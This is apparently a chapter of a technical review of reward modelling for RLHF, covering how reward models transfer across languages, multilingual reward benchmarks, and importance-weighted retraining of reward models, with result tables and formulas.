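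| Test dataset | Llama, plain | Llama, ANCHOR | Qwen3, plain | Qwen3, ANCHOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3-Preference | +1.7 | +3.6 | −3.1 | +0.3 |
| Anthropic's helpfulness data | +1.5 | +8.2 | 0.0 | −2.6 |
| UltraFeedback | +4.8 | +7.9 | +0.2 | +4.7 |

ANCHOR helped in five of these six cases and added about 14% to training time in a typical run. It did not help in the sixth, where the Qwen3 student did worse than its teacher on Anthropic's data, at any penalty strength the researchers tried. Across all the datasets, the average gap on unfamiliar data fell only from 6.4 to 5.5 points.

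Teacher and student always came from the same family, so the study provides little evidence about transfer from Llama to Qwen. Le and colleagues tested the students on pair accuracy and on picking the best of four answers, but did not train any policy by reinforcement learning. The Llama-based reward models in *RewardBench 2* did well on both kinds of test but failed under PPO.

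## Does a reward model trained in one language work in another?

A team that wants better answers in Spanish can score them with a reward model trained on English comparisons. In experiments with widely spoken languages, this has often improved policies about as much as using a reward model trained in the target language. The evidence is strongest for ranking several answers in the same language, and the scores themselves transfer less well.

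### Why it might work

Most backbones are trained on text in many languages and tend to give a sentence and its translation similar hidden representations. Training on a comparison also changes the scores of answers with similar representations, so the English comparison about the sky should raise the score of a Spanish explanation of Rayleigh scattering, even though no Spanish speaker has labelled anything.

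This helps only if people want the same things in both languages. Often they do, since a factual error makes a summary worse in Turkish as well as in English. But some requirements never come up in English comparisons. Wang and colleagues told the labellers of their multilingual comparisons to penalise answers in the wrong language. A reward model trained only on English answers to English prompts has had no chance to learn this rule.

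### Summaries in six languages, dialogue in three

Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024), in *Reuse Your Rewards*, trained reward models in several languages and used each one to improve policies in all of those languages. For summaries, they used Seahorse, a dataset in which people rated individual summaries in German, English, Spanish, Russian, Turkish and Vietnamese as good or bad. These reward models therefore learned from ratings instead of comparisons. For dialogue, they used comparisons of chatbot answers in English, Spanish and Russian from the public OpenAssistant dataset.

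The summarization experiments used mT5-XL, a multilingual Google model with 3.7 billion parameters, and the dialogue experiments used PaLM-2-XXS, a small Google model. The reward model and the policy always started from the same pretrained model. The researchers first fine-tuned each policy on example answers in the target language, then applied a reward model through best-of-64 sampling or reinforcement learning with PPO. Reinforcement learning didn't work well on the dialogue data, so their main dialogue results come from best-of-64.

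Native or advanced speakers of English and Spanish then compared the results with answers from the SFT model alone. For each combination of languages, they judged 250 pairs for reinforcement learning and 100 for best-of-n. The table gives the win rates against the SFT model, with approximate 95% intervals calculated from the number of pairs.

| Language of the reward model | English summaries, RL | Spanish summaries, RL | English dialogue, best-of-64 | Spanish dialogue, best-of-64 |
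|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 61% (55–67) | 66% (60–72) | 68% (58–77) | 52% (42–62) |
| Spanish | 59% (53–65) | 63% (57–69) | 71% (63–80) | 56% (47–66) |
| German | 64% (58–70) | 64% (58–70) | – | – |
| Russian | 62% (56–68) | 61% (55–67) | – | – |
| Turkish | 63% (57–69) | 65% (59–71) | – | – |
| Vietnamese | 66% (60–72) | 65% (59–71) | – | – |

With reinforcement learning, every foreign-language reward model clearly improved the summaries. Eight of the ten combinations had a higher win rate than the native reward model, but the largest advantage was under 5 points and could easily be due to chance. Best-of-n gave win rates of 52% to 63% for English summaries and 61% to 69% for Spanish ones. Because the margins of error were almost 10 points, some of the English results may reflect no improvement.

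The dialogue results are less consistent. The Spanish reward model clearly improved English answers, but neither reward model demonstrably improved Spanish ones. Language models judged the Spanish answers more favourably than people did. For Spanish answers chosen by the English reward model, the win rate was 65% according to PaLM-2-L, a larger Google model, and 58% according to GPT-4, but 52% according to people.

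PaLM-2-L is easier to trust on summaries, where it agreed with the human judges 65% of the time in English and 66% in Spanish, about as often as people agree with one another. It judged all 36 combinations of source and target language. With best-of-64, the average win rate was 58.8% for the 30 combinations with a foreign reward model and 58.7% for the six with a native one. The foreign reward model did better than the native one in 17 of the 30 cases. The win rate fell below 50% in only four combinations, where the Russian or Vietnamese reward model chose German or English summaries.

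In all five other languages, the English reward model beat the one trained in that language. It learned from 14,031 ratings, and the other five reward models learned from about 40,500 in total. A team that needed all six languages could have skipped those 40,500 ratings and got slightly better summaries, as judged by PaLM-2-L.

### Translating the labels instead

An alternative, called translate-train, is to translate the labelled texts into the target language and train a new reward model on them. Wu and colleagues tried this with Google Translate for all 30 combinations. The average win rate was 57.5%, compared with 58.8% when they used the source-language reward model directly.

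The gap between the two methods, 1.3 points overall, depended heavily on the source language. With English as the source, direct transfer averaged 64.7% and translate-train 58.7%. With the other five sources, the two methods differed by less than half a point. Direct transfer also takes less work, because one reward model serves every target language, while translate-train needs a new one for each. That extra work would be justified only if translate-train performed clearly better, which it didn't in this experiment.

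A language without labels may also lack example answers for supervised fine-tuning (SFT). To test this case, the researchers fine-tuned a model on translated English examples, then trained it with PPO on the English reward model's scores. The table compares the results with those from native examples. It shows win rates against the native SFT model, as judged by PaLM-2-L.

| Target language | Native examples | Translated examples |
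|---|---|---|
| German | 55.9% | 28.8% |
| Spanish | 58.5% | 57.0% |
| Russian | 52.6% | 56.5% |
| Turkish | 54.8% | 59.6% |
| Vietnamese | 56.6% | 51.9% |

Translated examples worked about as well as native ones except in German, where the training failed. The researchers suspect that their settings were the cause, because they didn't tune them for each pair of languages. Translated examples hurt best-of-n more, because it can only choose among answers the SFT model already writes. Much of that loss came from differences in the source articles rather than translation errors. Each language's examples came from a different mix of news and how-to articles, which differ in style, and the loss shrank when all the examples came from the same how-to website.

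### Why would a foreign reward model do better?

Wu and colleagues suggest that using a reward model trained in another language protects against over-optimisation. Suppose the raters of Turkish summaries happened to like ones containing a certain word. The Turkish reward model may learn to reward the word itself, and a Turkish policy can exploit this by using it more often. If the same reward model scores Spanish summaries instead, the policy hardly ever writes the word, so the mistake does no harm. The foreign reward model would then act as a regulariser, which keeps training from fitting accidental patterns.

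To test this, the researchers checked how much each reward model's scores depended on individual words. They fitted a bag-of-words linear regression, which predicts a summary's score only from the words it contains, ignoring their order. The regression explained 65% of the variation in scores ($R^2 = 0.65$) when a reward model scored summaries in its own language and 63% when it scored summaries in another.

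This is weak support, since the difference is only 0.02 and Wu and colleagues give no interval for it. A reward model that handled a foreign language less well and scored it more erratically would also have a slightly lower $R^2$. The words that predict a score may also reflect real quality, since a summary that mentions the main event of an article is better than one that doesn't. And at 63%, foreign reward models depend on words almost as much as native ones.

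The researchers offer two further arguments. The first is that foreign reward models seldom beat native ones when the native reward model itself was the judge. But best-of-n with the native reward model selects the answers that this judge scores highest, so the result would be much the same with or without accidental patterns. The second is that translate-train did worse than direct transfer, although both use the same human judgements. Poor translation would explain this equally well, as the researchers admit.

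The experiment also gave little opportunity for over-optimisation. Best-of-64 corresponds to a KL divergence of about 3.2, and none of the policies trained on summaries by reinforcement learning went beyond 4.4. A simpler explanation for the English reward model's success is that it was trained on 60% to 80% more ratings than any other, and perhaps better ones. More data can't fully explain the result, though, because a reward model trained on the English and German ratings together did no better than the English one alone.

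### What failed to predict success

In Wu and colleagues' experiments, a reward model's accuracy in predicting human ratings in the target language was a poor guide to which source language would work best. They ranked the source languages by this accuracy and by the win rates of the resulting policies, then compared the two rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. The average tau over the target languages was 0.1.

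The English reward model was the least accurate of the six on German ratings, at 62.2%, compared with 71.0% for the model trained on German. Yet using it for best-of-64 selection gave the best German summaries, according to PaLM-2-L. The way accuracy was measured may partly explain this. Classifying a single summary as good or bad requires a cut-off score, so if all the model's German scores are too high or too low, it will misclassify many summaries. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, which such a shift doesn't change. Measuring how often the model scores the better of two summaries higher would have avoided this problem, but the Seahorse ratings don't come in pairs.

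Similarity between languages didn't predict success either. For each of 123 features of grammar and sound, the researchers compared win rates between language pairs that shared the feature and pairs that didn't. The difference was significant at the 5% level for only four features, fewer than the six or so expected by chance, and for none after correction for the number of tests. The ranking of source languages also didn't match the amount of text in each language in mT5's pretraining data. Russian, the only one of the six languages in a non-Latin script, was a relatively poor source, but a single language is too little evidence for a general conclusion about scripts.

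With six languages, these tests could detect only strong relationships. A source language that worked well for one target usually worked well for others, especially with best-of-n. A team can therefore test its reward model in a language where it already has judges and expect roughly the same result in another, provided it uses the same method in both. The Vietnamese reward model, for example, was the best source for English summaries with reinforcement learning but among the worst with best-of-n.

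### English labels against translated ones

In *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024) used decoder-only models, the kind behind most current chatbots. They combined five English datasets into about 86,000 comparisons, many labelled by other reward models, and machine-translated them into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese. They trained a separate reward model on each version and tested them all on translations of RewardBench. The next table compares the accuracy of the English reward model with that of the model trained on translations into the test language.

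| Test language | Llama 3.2 3B, translated | Llama 3.2 3B, English | Qwen2.5 3B, translated | Qwen2.5 3B, English | Qwen2.5 7B, translated | Qwen2.5 7B, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 75.0% | 79.3% | 75.5% | 78.1% | 81.0% | 80.1% |
| Italian | 73.0% | 79.0% | 75.8% | 79.0% | 79.1% | 80.0% |
| Korean | 67.3% | 71.6% | 68.5% | 72.8% | 72.7% | 73.3% |
| Chinese | 65.6% | 70.2% | 69.4% | 72.2% | 69.6% | 70.7% |

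The English reward model was ahead in every language with the small backbones, by an average of 4.8 points with Llama and 3.2 with Qwen. Hong and colleagues conclude that English is a common language for reward modelling. But with the larger Qwen backbone, reported in the appendix, the English model's average advantage was only 0.4 points. The Spanish reward model there averaged 75.6% across Italian, Korean and Chinese, slightly above the English model's 74.7%.

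The experiment shows that original English data is at least as good as machine translations of it, which agrees with the translate-train result. It doesn't show that English labels are better than real Chinese ones, because none of these reward models were trained on comparisons by native speakers. Damage from translation could explain much of the gap. With the Llama backbone, the English reward model was 27 points more accurate than the Chinese one on reasoning questions, which include a lot of code, but 14 points less accurate on ordinary Chinese chat.

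### What training does to the representations

To explain the advantage of English, Hong and colleagues examined how training changes the backbone. They took passages that exist in all five languages and stacked the five hidden representations of each passage into a matrix. They then calculated the share of the largest singular value:

$$f = \frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_1 + \sigma_2 + \dots + \sigma_5}$$

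A singular value measures how much of the matrix lies along one direction. $f$ is 1 if all five versions of a passage point the same way, and 0.2 if they have equal lengths and are at right angles to one another. Training on English changed $f$ least from its value in the original model, and training on Korean moved it furthest towards 1. Reward models whose backbones changed more also tended to be less accurate.

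The likely reason a higher $f$ didn't help is that a backbone needs both similar representations of translations and enough detail to tell a good answer from a slightly worse one. If training merges the five versions of a passage, it may also merge those two answers. Transfer could therefore still depend on translations looking alike inside the network. The measurement can't confirm this explanation, because it only compares translations of the same text.

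It also doesn't show that changed representations cause lower accuracy, since errors in translated training data could plausibly cause both. The researchers also found that Llama and Qwen give tokens of different languages embeddings of similar length, while two models pretrained mostly on English don't. They take this as a sign that multilingual backbones are worth preserving. Training reward models from the two English-centred models would have tested this directly, but the paper doesn't report doing so.

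The team also used the reward models to train policies. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered 10,000 translated prompts four times each, a reward model picked the best and worst answers to each prompt, and the team trained the policy on these pairs with DPO. GPT-4o then compared the policy's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's. Training with the English reward model raised the policy's win rate in all four languages, by up to 9.3 points in Spanish. In three of the languages, the English reward model did better than the reward models trained on translations, and in Chinese it tied.

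### Results since 2024

Both projects used models that are small and old by current standards. In the first, every reward model and its policy derived from the same multilingual model. In the second, the policy belonged to the same family as one of the two reward model backbones. Neither project shows what happens when a reward model is used both in a new language and with a policy from a different model family.

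Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026), in *CroCo*, used a reward model built on Qwen3-8B and trained only on English preferences. It scored answers from EuroLLM-9B and a 3-billion-parameter Aya model, neither of which descends from Qwen. Each policy wrote 64 answers to every prompt, and the researchers used the scores to select pairs for DPO. They then had a language model compare the trained policies with the originals on open-ended prompts.

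With Qwen3.6 as the judge, EuroLLM's length-adjusted win rate ranged from 53.8% to 58.4% across seven languages. It was 54.9% in English and higher in four of the other six, so the English-trained reward model didn't give English an advantage. Aya gained more, with win rates of 55.5% to 66.3%. But Qwen3.6 comes from the same model family as the reward model's backbone, so the two may score answers similarly. With Magistral, a judge from another family, win rates were 51.1% to 56.9% for EuroLLM and 47.4% to 54.9% for Aya, which fell below 50% in Danish and English.

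Scores on tests with fixed answers changed little, by at most 3.6 points for EuroLLM and 0.6 for Aya. Zhang and colleagues used no human judges and tested only European languages written in Latin script. Their results show that an English-trained reward model can be useful to an unrelated policy. They did not compare it with a reward model trained on native labels, so the results don't show how much those labels would have added.

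Other work suggests that transfer between languages is limited. *mR3* (2025) reports that a group of reward models trained only on English led on the English RewardBench but fell behind on multilingual tests. In *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025), English-trained reward models picked the preferred Reddit comment in 57% to 68% of pairs translated into Korean, Thai or Chinese, compared with 51% to 60% for the untrained backbone. *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* (2025) found that DPO's implicit rewards also transfer from English, but that the transfer depends heavily on the model's existing ability in the target language.

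*Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026) tested four reward models and four prompted judges on the same professionally translated prompts and answers in 23 languages. They generally ranked pairs of answers correctly, often with accuracy above 90%, but their average scores varied with the language. Languages with less text on the web tended to get higher scores, and English got the lowest average score from the reward models. One answer that accepted the premise of a loaded question about free speech scored −4.51 in English and +3.57 in Ukrainian.

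This shift does no harm when a reward model compares answers to one prompt in one language, as in the best-of-n tests by Wu and colleagues, because it cancels out. It can do harm when the policy can answer in more than one language. If the same answer scores higher in Hindi, training could push the policy towards Hindi whatever language the user writes in, and a reward model trained on English comparisons hasn't learned to penalise the switch. Zhou and colleagues raise this possibility but didn't train a policy to test it.

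Using the same score cut-off for all languages is also unsafe, for example when a team keeps only high-scoring answers. The share of answers that passed differed between languages by up to 43 percentage points. Shifting each language's scores by a constant removed about 61% of this gap on average. The rest remained partly because scores are more spread out in some languages than in others, and a constant shift doesn't change the spread.

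## Where does transfer between languages fall short?

The experiments that found good transfer mostly used European languages and a few widely spoken Asian ones. *M-REWARDBENCH* (Gureja, Miranda and colleagues, 2024) tested more than 20 reward models in 23 languages, including Hindi, Hebrew, Persian and Greek. All of the models were less accurate on average across those 23 languages than in English.

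The benchmark, M-RewardBench, is a translation of RewardBench. The team ran the prompts and answers through Google Translate, then removed pairs that only make sense in English and some coding questions that translate badly, leaving 2,869 pairs per language. Native speakers of Hindi, Indonesian and Spanish judged a sample, and after corrections they agreed with the benchmark's labels 94% to 98% of the time.

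### The drop from English

Language models prompted to act as judges scored an average of about 3 percentage points lower in other languages than in English. Reward models with a scalar head and implicit reward models trained with DPO both dropped by an average of more than 8 points. The table shows the average drop for the ten models with the best multilingual scores. Seven are prompted judges, two have a scalar head and one is implicit.

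| Kind of question | Prompted judges | Scalar and implicit reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 1.7 | 17.1 |
| Difficult chat | 6.1 | 4.8 |
| Safety | 4.4 | 8.9 |
| Reasoning | 1.6 | 3.4 |

Nearly all of the loss in ordinary chat comes from the three models in the last column. Model size doesn't explain the loss, because the prompted judge Gemma 2 9B lost only 0.6 points in chat, while a scalar reward model with 8 billion parameters lost 20.8. Reasoning scores probably fell least because much of that category is code and mathematics, which look similar in every language.

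Scalar reward models did better at judging translations between English and either German or Chinese. Human translators had rated the candidate translations for this task. The best scalar model, Eurus RM 7B, averaged 80.0%, close to GPT-4o's 82.5%.

Average accuracy across all the models ranged from 62.8% in Arabic to 68.7% in Portuguese. It tended to be higher for languages with more text and other resources, and for those written in Latin or Cyrillic script. These properties overlap, so the averages don't show which of them matters.

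### Scores since 2024

GPT-4 Turbo had the highest score in the original M-RewardBench tests, 83.5%. By 2026, Zhang and colleagues measured 90.8% for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B as a prompted judge. Their scalar reward model, trained only on English preference labels, scored 88.2%, up from 76.2% for the best scalar reward model in 2024.

Multilingual training can still help. *mR3*, released in October 2025, is a family of generative reward models trained on 100,000 examples in 72 languages. The examples combine human preferences with questions on general knowledge, mathematics, code and safety, and GPT-OSS-120B wrote the reasoning that the models learn to imitate. The table compares the mR3 models with R3, an English-only family of the same type, and with the original Qwen3 models. IndoPref is a separate test of preferences in Indonesian.

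| Model | M-RewardBench | English RewardBench | IndoPref |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 84.5% | 88.0% | 68.8% |
| R3, 4B | 84.6% | 87.5% | 70.8% |
| mR3, 4B | 87.6% | 89.7% | 72.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 88.5% | 89.7% | 73.2% |
| R3, 14B | 88.1% | 91.0% | 72.7% |
| mR3, 14B | 89.2% | 90.8% | 74.1% |

With 4 billion parameters, the multilingual model scored 3.0 points higher than the English-only model on M-RewardBench. It also scored 2.2 points higher in English, so much of the gain may have nothing to do with language. With 14 billion parameters, the multilingual model's lead on M-RewardBench was only 1.1 points. The R3 models in the table were trained on only 4,000 or 14,000 examples.

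The researchers also used the 14-billion-parameter mR3 to train a Qwen3 policy with DPO. The policy's win rate against GPT-4.1-mini, which was also the judge, rose from 49.1% to 57.3% in English and from 39.1% to 45.2% on average over 23 languages. The gap between English and the average therefore widened from 10.0 to 12.1 percentage points. The 23-language average rose more, to 47.0%, with a 49-billion-parameter reward model that scored slightly lower than mR3 on M-RewardBench.

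### Which failures can new labels fix?

A reward model may fail because its backbone knows the language poorly. Tülu 2.5 13B, a scalar reward model, picked the better answer in 75.2% of M-RewardBench's Portuguese pairs but only 56.3% of the Hindi ones, not far above guessing. GPT-4 Turbo scored 83.9% and 83.2% on the same pairs, so the Hindi translations contained enough information to identify the better answer. New preference labels are a poor remedy because each one records only which of two texts is better and can't teach a network much vocabulary or grammar, so it is better to use a backbone pretrained on more Hindi.

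Some apparent failures of transfer come from translation errors in the test. In one English pair, the prompt asks for two rhymes for "moon" and the preferred answer is "soon, loon". The preferred answer is wrong in Spanish, because *luna* ("moon") doesn't rhyme with *pronto* ("soon"). Gureja and colleagues removed this pair, but other translation errors are harder to spot. The same reward models scored 1 to 3 points lower when the team replaced Google Translate with a weaker translation system. Part of the drop in scores between English and other languages may therefore come from translation error. Human translations might reduce the drop further, but the team didn't test this. More training labels can't correct a faulty test. That would require testing on pairs originally written in the target language and labelled by people.

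People in different places may also prefer different answers, and this is the failure that only new labels from those people can fix. M-RewardBench provides only thin evidence of such differences, because a few choices by the researchers themselves can't separate culture from personal taste. Team members who spoke Indonesian or Spanish gave their own preferences on 50 pairs. One Indonesian example of disagreement is a question about making valerian or kava tea for anxiety, where one answer gives guidance and the other refuses.

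In the larger check with native speakers, most disagreements were about safety, with speakers choosing a helpful but harmful answer where the English label marked a refusal as better. Gureja and colleagues treated these choices as annotation errors, discussed them with the speakers and updated the labels to match what the safety questions were meant to test. Some may well have been errors, but if the speakers really preferred the helpful answers, the correction removed the kind of difference that a check by native speakers could reveal.

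HelpSteer3-Preference is more informative, because people judged answers that models had written directly in 13 languages. Wang and colleagues trained one 49-billion-parameter generative reward model on English comparisons and another on the multilingual data. *mR3* reports that the multilingual model scored 0.8 points higher than the English one on M-RewardBench, 0.9 points higher in English and 1.2 points lower on IndoPref.

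Neither test is well suited to measuring whether native labels help, so the results are less discouraging than they look. M-RewardBench contains translated English preferences, so learning what Korean users like doesn't improve a reward model's score on it. IndoPref tests native preferences, but HelpSteer3-Preference has very few Indonesian comparisons from which to learn them. A fair test would need plenty of native labels in one language for training, and separate ones for testing.

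### One hundred comparisons in the target language

In *Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment*, Lin, Son and colleagues (2026) try to learn more from each label in languages that have few. They use comparisons in other languages to find starting parameters from which a reward model can learn a new language quickly, an approach called meta-learning.

At the inner level, the program picks a language $\tau$, makes a temporary copy of the reward model and updates it on some comparisons in that language. At the outer level, it tests the copy on fresh comparisons in the same language. It then adjusts the shared starting parameters $\phi$ so that such copies do better after their update. Training repeats this across languages to minimise

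$$\mathcal{L}_M(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_\tau\big[\mathcal{L}\big(\phi - \alpha \nabla \mathcal{L}(\phi;\tau);\, \tau\big)\big]$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the usual Bradley–Terry loss and $\alpha$ is the size of the inner step. Setting $\alpha$ to zero gives ordinary joint training on all the languages.

A reward model with a single parameter $\phi$ illustrates the difference between joint training and meta-learning. Suppose its loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}\phi^2$ in one language and $2(\phi-1)^2$ in another. Joint training settles at $\phi = 0.8$, where the sum of the losses is lowest. After one gradient step in each language from that value, with step size $\alpha = 0.2$, the total loss is 0.21. Meta-learning would start at $\phi = 0.2$, closer to the best value for the first language, where the model learns more slowly. One step in each language from there gives a total loss of 0.06.

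After meta-training, the reward model is trained as usual on 100 comparisons in the target language. The main reinforcement learning experiments used reward models with 1.7 billion parameters to train a very small policy, the 270-million-parameter Gemma 3. Meta-training used Romance languages other than the target. The table gives win rates against the untrained policy.

| Target language | 100 comparisons only | After joint training | After meta-training |
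|---|---|---|---|
| French | 49.1% | 64.6% | 66.2% |
| Catalan | 50.0% | 63.0% | 63.3% |
| Romanian | 60.3% | 63.4% | 85.2% |
| Arabic | 50.7% | 59.3% | 76.9% |
| Slovak | 76.2% | 75.6% | 77.3% |
| Indonesian | 48.7% | 44.2% | 82.1% |

Meta-training added 33.4 percentage points for Indonesian, which matches the advertised improvement of "up to 33.4%", but it hardly helped Slovak. For French and Catalan, joint training did almost as well as meta-training, so most of their gain came from having data in related languages.

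The gains were also smaller when Lin and colleagues applied the same idea to DPO with a larger policy model, the 7.1-billion-parameter BLOOM. With 100 comparisons, meta-training beat ordinary DPO by 5 to 8 points in French, Catalan and Romanian, and it beat joint training by 1 to 5 points. With 40,000 comparisons, joint training was ahead in all three languages.

The choice of languages for meta-training made little difference. BLOOM adapted to French about equally well after meta-training on four Romance languages, on a group that included Vietnamese and Arabic, and on one that included Chinese and Bengali. Wu and colleagues had likewise found that similarity between languages didn't predict which reward models would transfer well.

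The figure of 100 excludes the at least 16,000 comparisons in other languages used to meta-train the reward model, and the 100 or more example answers in the target language used for supervised fine-tuning. The researchers measured win rates with a separate reward model trained on the full preference dataset and used no human judges. Some wins may also reflect very basic progress, such as answering in the right language. The untrained 270-million-parameter policy answered a sample Romanian prompt in English.

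Most of the comparisons came from Okapi, a dataset whose makers translated English instructions, had a model answer them, translated the answers back into English and had ChatGPT rank them. ChatGPT therefore supplied the preferences in every language. The experiments show that a reward model can adapt to new wording with few labels, but not how many it would need to learn different preferences.

### Unlabelled text in the target language

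A team with no labels in the target language may still have plenty of text in it. DIAL, the method in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, uses this text to make the reward model's backbone represent English and the target language similarly, so that what the model learns from English comparisons also applies to the target language.

DIAL adds a second output, the critic, beside the reward model's scalar head. The critic gives each text a number $d$ and tries to make the average for English as much higher than the average for the target language as it can. The backbone trains against it and tries to remove the gap:

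$$\min_\theta \max_\psi\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{English}}[d_{\theta,\psi}] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{target}}[d_{\theta,\psi}] - \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{grad}}(\psi)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the backbone's parameters and $\psi$ for the critic's. The last term penalises the critic if its output changes too steeply between similar representations. Without this term, the critic could widen the gap just by scaling up its outputs. The largest gap the critic can produce under this penalty approximates the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one set of representations would have to move to match the other.

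Meanwhile, the scalar head and backbone train on English comparisons with the Bradley–Terry loss. This loss requires the reward model to tell good answers from bad ones, which prevents the useless solution of giving every text the same representation.

The researchers tested DIAL on Reddit comments about legal advice, science and simple explanations, using a 2-billion-parameter Gemma backbone. The table shows accuracy averaged over the three subjects.

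| Training data | Korean | Thai | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| English comparisons | 60.7% | 62.7% | 62.7% |
| English comparisons and unlabelled target text (DIAL) | 66.3% | 66.3% | 65.7% |
| Target-language comparisons | 66.0% | 66.0% | 65.7% |
| English and target-language comparisons | 67.3% | 68.7% | 67.7% |

DIAL did about as well as training on labelled comparisons in the target language. It did better than training on English comparisons alone in eight of the nine combinations of subject and language. The exception was simple explanations in Chinese, where a reward model trained only on English comparisons already matched one trained on Chinese comparisons.

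The conditions were unusually favourable, however, because the Korean, Thai and Chinese texts were machine translations of Reddit data and so differed from the English data in language but hardly in subject. Real Korean users ask about Korean law and schools. If the English data has nothing similar, forcing the two sets of representations together could match texts that have little in common. The researchers warn that their method can align the wrong features.

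Their theoretical guarantee shows another limit. If $\epsilon$ is the reward model's error and $W$ the Wasserstein distance, then

$$\epsilon_{\text{target}} \le \epsilon_{\text{English}} + \tfrac{K}{2}\, W$$

where $K$ limits how quickly the score can change between similar inputs. The proof assumes that the same true reward function holds in both languages. If Thai and English speakers want different answers, reducing $W$ to zero won't correct the error, and it may make the reward model worse at noticing the difference. Unlabelled text shows how people write, but not which answers they prefer.

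### Using the policy's own answers

Zhang and colleagues used no labels or human-written answers in the target languages. Their method, CroCo, builds DPO pairs from 64 answers that the policy generates for each translated prompt. The chosen answer is the one that the English-trained reward model scores highest. The rejected answer is the one with a score closest to $\mu - 2\sigma$, where $\mu$ is the mean of the 64 scores and $\sigma$ is their standard deviation. If the mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 1.5, the rejected answer is the one with a score closest to −1.

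The source of the training answers made a large difference. Fine-tuning EuroLLM-9B on standard example answers, translated for every language but English, lowered its average score on tests with fixed answers by 3.8 to 9.9 points in each of seven languages. DPO on pairs of the model's own answers never lowered the average by more than 1.3 points and usually raised it slightly.

Fine-tuning and DPO differ in more than the source of the answers, so the researchers also ran DPO on pairs that other models had written. The gains were smaller, and the source of the answers mattered more than the quality of the model that wrote them. This fits Sun and colleagues' result for Llama but not their results for weaker models. Generating new answers during training brought no further improvement, so a team could write and score all the pairs once, before training.

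With Qwen3.6 as the judge, both trained policies also beat their starting models in Irish, Welsh, Maltese and Galician. M-RewardBench covers none of these, so the reward model's and the judge's high scores on it don't show that either can recognise a good answer in these languages.

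## Can a reward model be updated without new human labels?

A team whose policy has changed may not have the money or the weeks needed to collect new human comparisons. It can still retrain the reward model by making better use of its old comparisons, or by using new labels generated by a separate language model or by the reward model itself.

### Reweighting old comparisons

Some old comparisons are between answers that the new policy rarely produces. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) gives more weight to the comparisons that are still relevant, using importance weighting, a statistical technique for estimating an average over one population from a sample of another.

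The chance that a particular comparison enters a dataset is a product. It multiplies the probability of the prompt, the probability that the policy writes each of the two answers, and the probability that a person prefers the one they chose. Only the answer probabilities depend on the policy. Dividing the chance under the new policy by the chance under the old one therefore leaves

$$w = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y_c \mid x)\; \pi_{\text{new}}(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_c \mid x)\; \pi_{\text{old}}(y_r \mid x)}$$

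The reward model then trains on the old comparisons again, with each one's loss multiplied by its weight:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i \log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x_i,y_{c,i}) - r_\theta(x_i,y_{r,i})\big)$$

With unlimited data, this would give a reward model as good as one trained on fresh comparisons of the new policy's answers.

Suppose the old and new policies answer the question about the blue sky with these invented probabilities:

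| Answer | Old policy | New policy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 40% | 10% | 0.25 |
| Precise | 10% | 40% | 4 |
| Precise but padded | 5% | 20% | 4 |

People compared the precise answer with each of the others and preferred it both times. The comparison with the vague answer gets a weight of $4 \times 0.25 = 1$, and the comparison with the padded answer gets $4 \times 4 = 16$.

A very crude reward model might be able to score answers only by their length. The precise answer is one unit longer than the vague one and one unit shorter than the padded one, so the longer answer won the first comparison and lost the second. With equal weights, the loss is lowest when length has no effect on the score. With weights of 1 and 16 respectively, it is lowest when each unit of length subtracts $\ln 16 \approx 2.8$ from the score. This penalty helps train the new policy not to pad its answers,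 but it also makes the reward model rank the vague answer above the precise one.

A better reward model could rank all three answers correctly, and the weights would then matter much less. Importance weighting helps when a reward model can't represent people's preferences exactly, which Ackermann and colleagues assume is generally the case.

### Why large weights are a problem

Suppose that 990 of 1,000 comparisons have a weight of 0.1 and the other ten have a weight of 90. The average weight is about 1, but those ten comparisons account for 90% of the total weight. The usual formula for the effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2 / \sum w^2$, gives about 12. One careless label among the ten could change the reward model noticeably, and another sample of 1,000 might contain no such comparisons.

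Ackermann and colleagues prove a bound that shows the same problem. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the reward model's loss on the new policy's answers exceeds the lowest achievable loss by at most

$$4W\,\mathfrak{R}_N + W C \sqrt{\frac{2}{N} \ln \frac{2}{\delta}}$$

Here $W$ is the largest possible weight, $C$ is the largest possible loss on one comparison, and $\mathfrak{R}_N$ measures how easily this type of reward model fits random labels. If $W$ doubles, the team needs four times as many comparisons to keep the second term the same.

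Weights for real answers can be enormous. If each token of a 100-token answer becomes 10% more probable, the whole answer becomes about 14,000 times more probable, and a comparison of two such answers has a weight of about 190 million. The researchers flatten the weights by raising them to the power 0.001, which turns 190 million into 1.02. This solves the variance problem but makes the reweighted loss almost the same as the ordinary one.

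### How much did the weights help?

The researchers retrained the reward model after every 100,000 training samples, because retraining it after every policy update would take too long. Each time, they also reset the value function and made the current policy the new reference for the KL penalty. They used an existing 8-billion-parameter reward model instead of people to label the comparisons and judge the results. The table gives win rates against reference answers.

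| Task and policy | Ordinary training | One correction | Two corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

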